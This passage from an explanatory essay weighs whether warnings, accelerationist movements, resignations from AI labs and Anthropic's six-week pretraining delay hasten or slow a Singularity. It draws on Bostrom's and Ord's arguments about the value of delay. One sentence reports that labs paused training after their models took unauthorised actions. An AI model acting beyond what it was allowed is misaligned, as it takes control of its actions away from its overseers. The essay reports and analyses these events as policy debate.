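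Yudkowsky may have hastened AI more by warning about it than by promoting it. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and that he had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. AGI here means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Altman was needling an opponent, and investors would surely have noticed AI once neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012. Still, telling ambitious people that a technology will decide the future is a good way to interest them in building it.

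In 2022, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, revived the wish to hasten the Singularity. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and his allies argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour whatever captures and uses more energy, that intelligence and markets are the latest means of doing so, and that people should help the process along. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a more familiar reason in a 2023 manifesto, arguing that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented.

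If physics guarantees the result, as the thermodynamic argument claims, the movement isn't needed to bring it about. The movement could still change the date, but any such effect is hard to find because engineers and investors already had strong financial reasons to build AI quickly. It could matter more in politics, where a campaign might prevent a delay of, say, two years.

### Resignations and appeals

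People who want a slower pace can withhold their own work and try to persuade others. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought those at Anthropic had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

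Coxon's departure probably changed very little. In the earlier example, losing an average researcher would delay the date by about five minutes if Anthropic hired a replacement who was 95% as productive. Any larger effect had to come from the announcement, which had over 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of it. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

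Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down (*Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, The Straits Times, 2026). The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but much of the pressure to slow down predated him. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had asked for ways to slow automated AI development, and both companies had already paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions.

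Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he thinks a year of incidents and breakthroughs had dried out by September. He also thinks Coxon had no idea what would follow. On this account, somebody else would soon have set off the same reaction. According to *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Benton had left two weeks before Coxon and was already planning to explain why. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported another departure at the start of October, David Robinson's, and said he wanted laboratories to run like nuclear plants. Coxon may therefore have brought the public argument forward by only a few weeks.

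The most tangible slowdown since then came from Amodei himself. In a second essay, published in November and covered by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

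If Anthropic does a fifth of the world's AI research and the delay had stopped all of Anthropic's work, the field would have lost about eight days. The delay stopped only one kind of training, so the actual loss was smaller. If Coxon's announcement raised the chance of the decision by ten percentage points, his expected share of the lost time is at most 20 hours. That is small, but over 200 times the five minutes he could expect from quitting quietly.

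The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further and urged laboratory staff who prioritize safety to quit. In an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he told them that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also blamed the fatalism that Coxon had described among colleagues who thought the race would go on whatever they did. Staff who left could go to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

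A mass departure would cause a longer delay than a single one, though a shorter one than its size suggests. If 1,300 of the model's 100,000 researchers left with 20 years to go, they would delay the Singularity by about three months, or about five days if the companies replaced them with people 95% as productive. The people most likely to answer Bengio's appeal are also the most worried about safety, and their replacements might be less willing to object to a dangerous release. Bengio concedes that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks.

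In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case for staying. He thinks a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, since they copy whatever attracts good staff and customers. He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. Yet he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So even by his own account, it is unclear whether his company has brought the date forward or pushed it back. He defends the company mainly on the grounds that it makes the outcome safer.

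### What a change of date is worth

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. If humanity could one day fill the surrounding galaxies with people, each second of delay would lose more than a hundred trillion possible lives. But those galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose only a minute fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If a billion years were available, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time.

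The balance changes for someone who cares only about people alive now, many of whom will die if life-extending technology comes late. Slightly under 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If a Singularity would save everyone still living, a year's delay is worthwhile on this view only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. Removing all of a 10% risk, Hubinger's minimum, would justify a delay of about 13 years, but not a century. People who want to hasten a Singularity and people who want to delay it disagree largely about how large the risk is, how much of it extra time would remove, and whose lives count.

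In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord asks what is gained by moving all progress forward if the end of humanity moves forward with it. Suppose humanity lasts four periods, and life is worth 1 in the first period and twice as much in each one after that. The table shows what happens if people skip the first stage and start at the second.

| Case | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
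|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Advance, end date unchanged | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| Advance, end comes one period sooner | 2 | 4 | 8 | – | 14 |

If an asteroid will end human history on a fixed date, faster progress before then can double history's total value. If people's own technology will end it, faster progress brings the same end sooner, and people lose the early period they skipped. A Singularity that is itself dangerous mostly fits the second case, so bringing it forward gains little unless it also protects people from other threats.

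A third group would rather change the order in which technologies arrive than the overall pace. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to e/acc in 2023 with "d/acc", a proposal to accelerate defensive technologies such as vaccines and secure software.

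Reordering can cause little delay when the protective field is small. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and 100,000 on making AI more capable, with 20 years to go. Moving 1,000 people from the larger field to the smaller one doubles the safety effort and delays the date by about two and a half months. One reader of StanislavKrym's post noticed that Anthropic was making this kind of transfer as well as delaying its training.

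The two kinds of work overlap. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They wanted machines to follow human wishes that are hard to write down as rules. Five years later OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money and talent into AI development.
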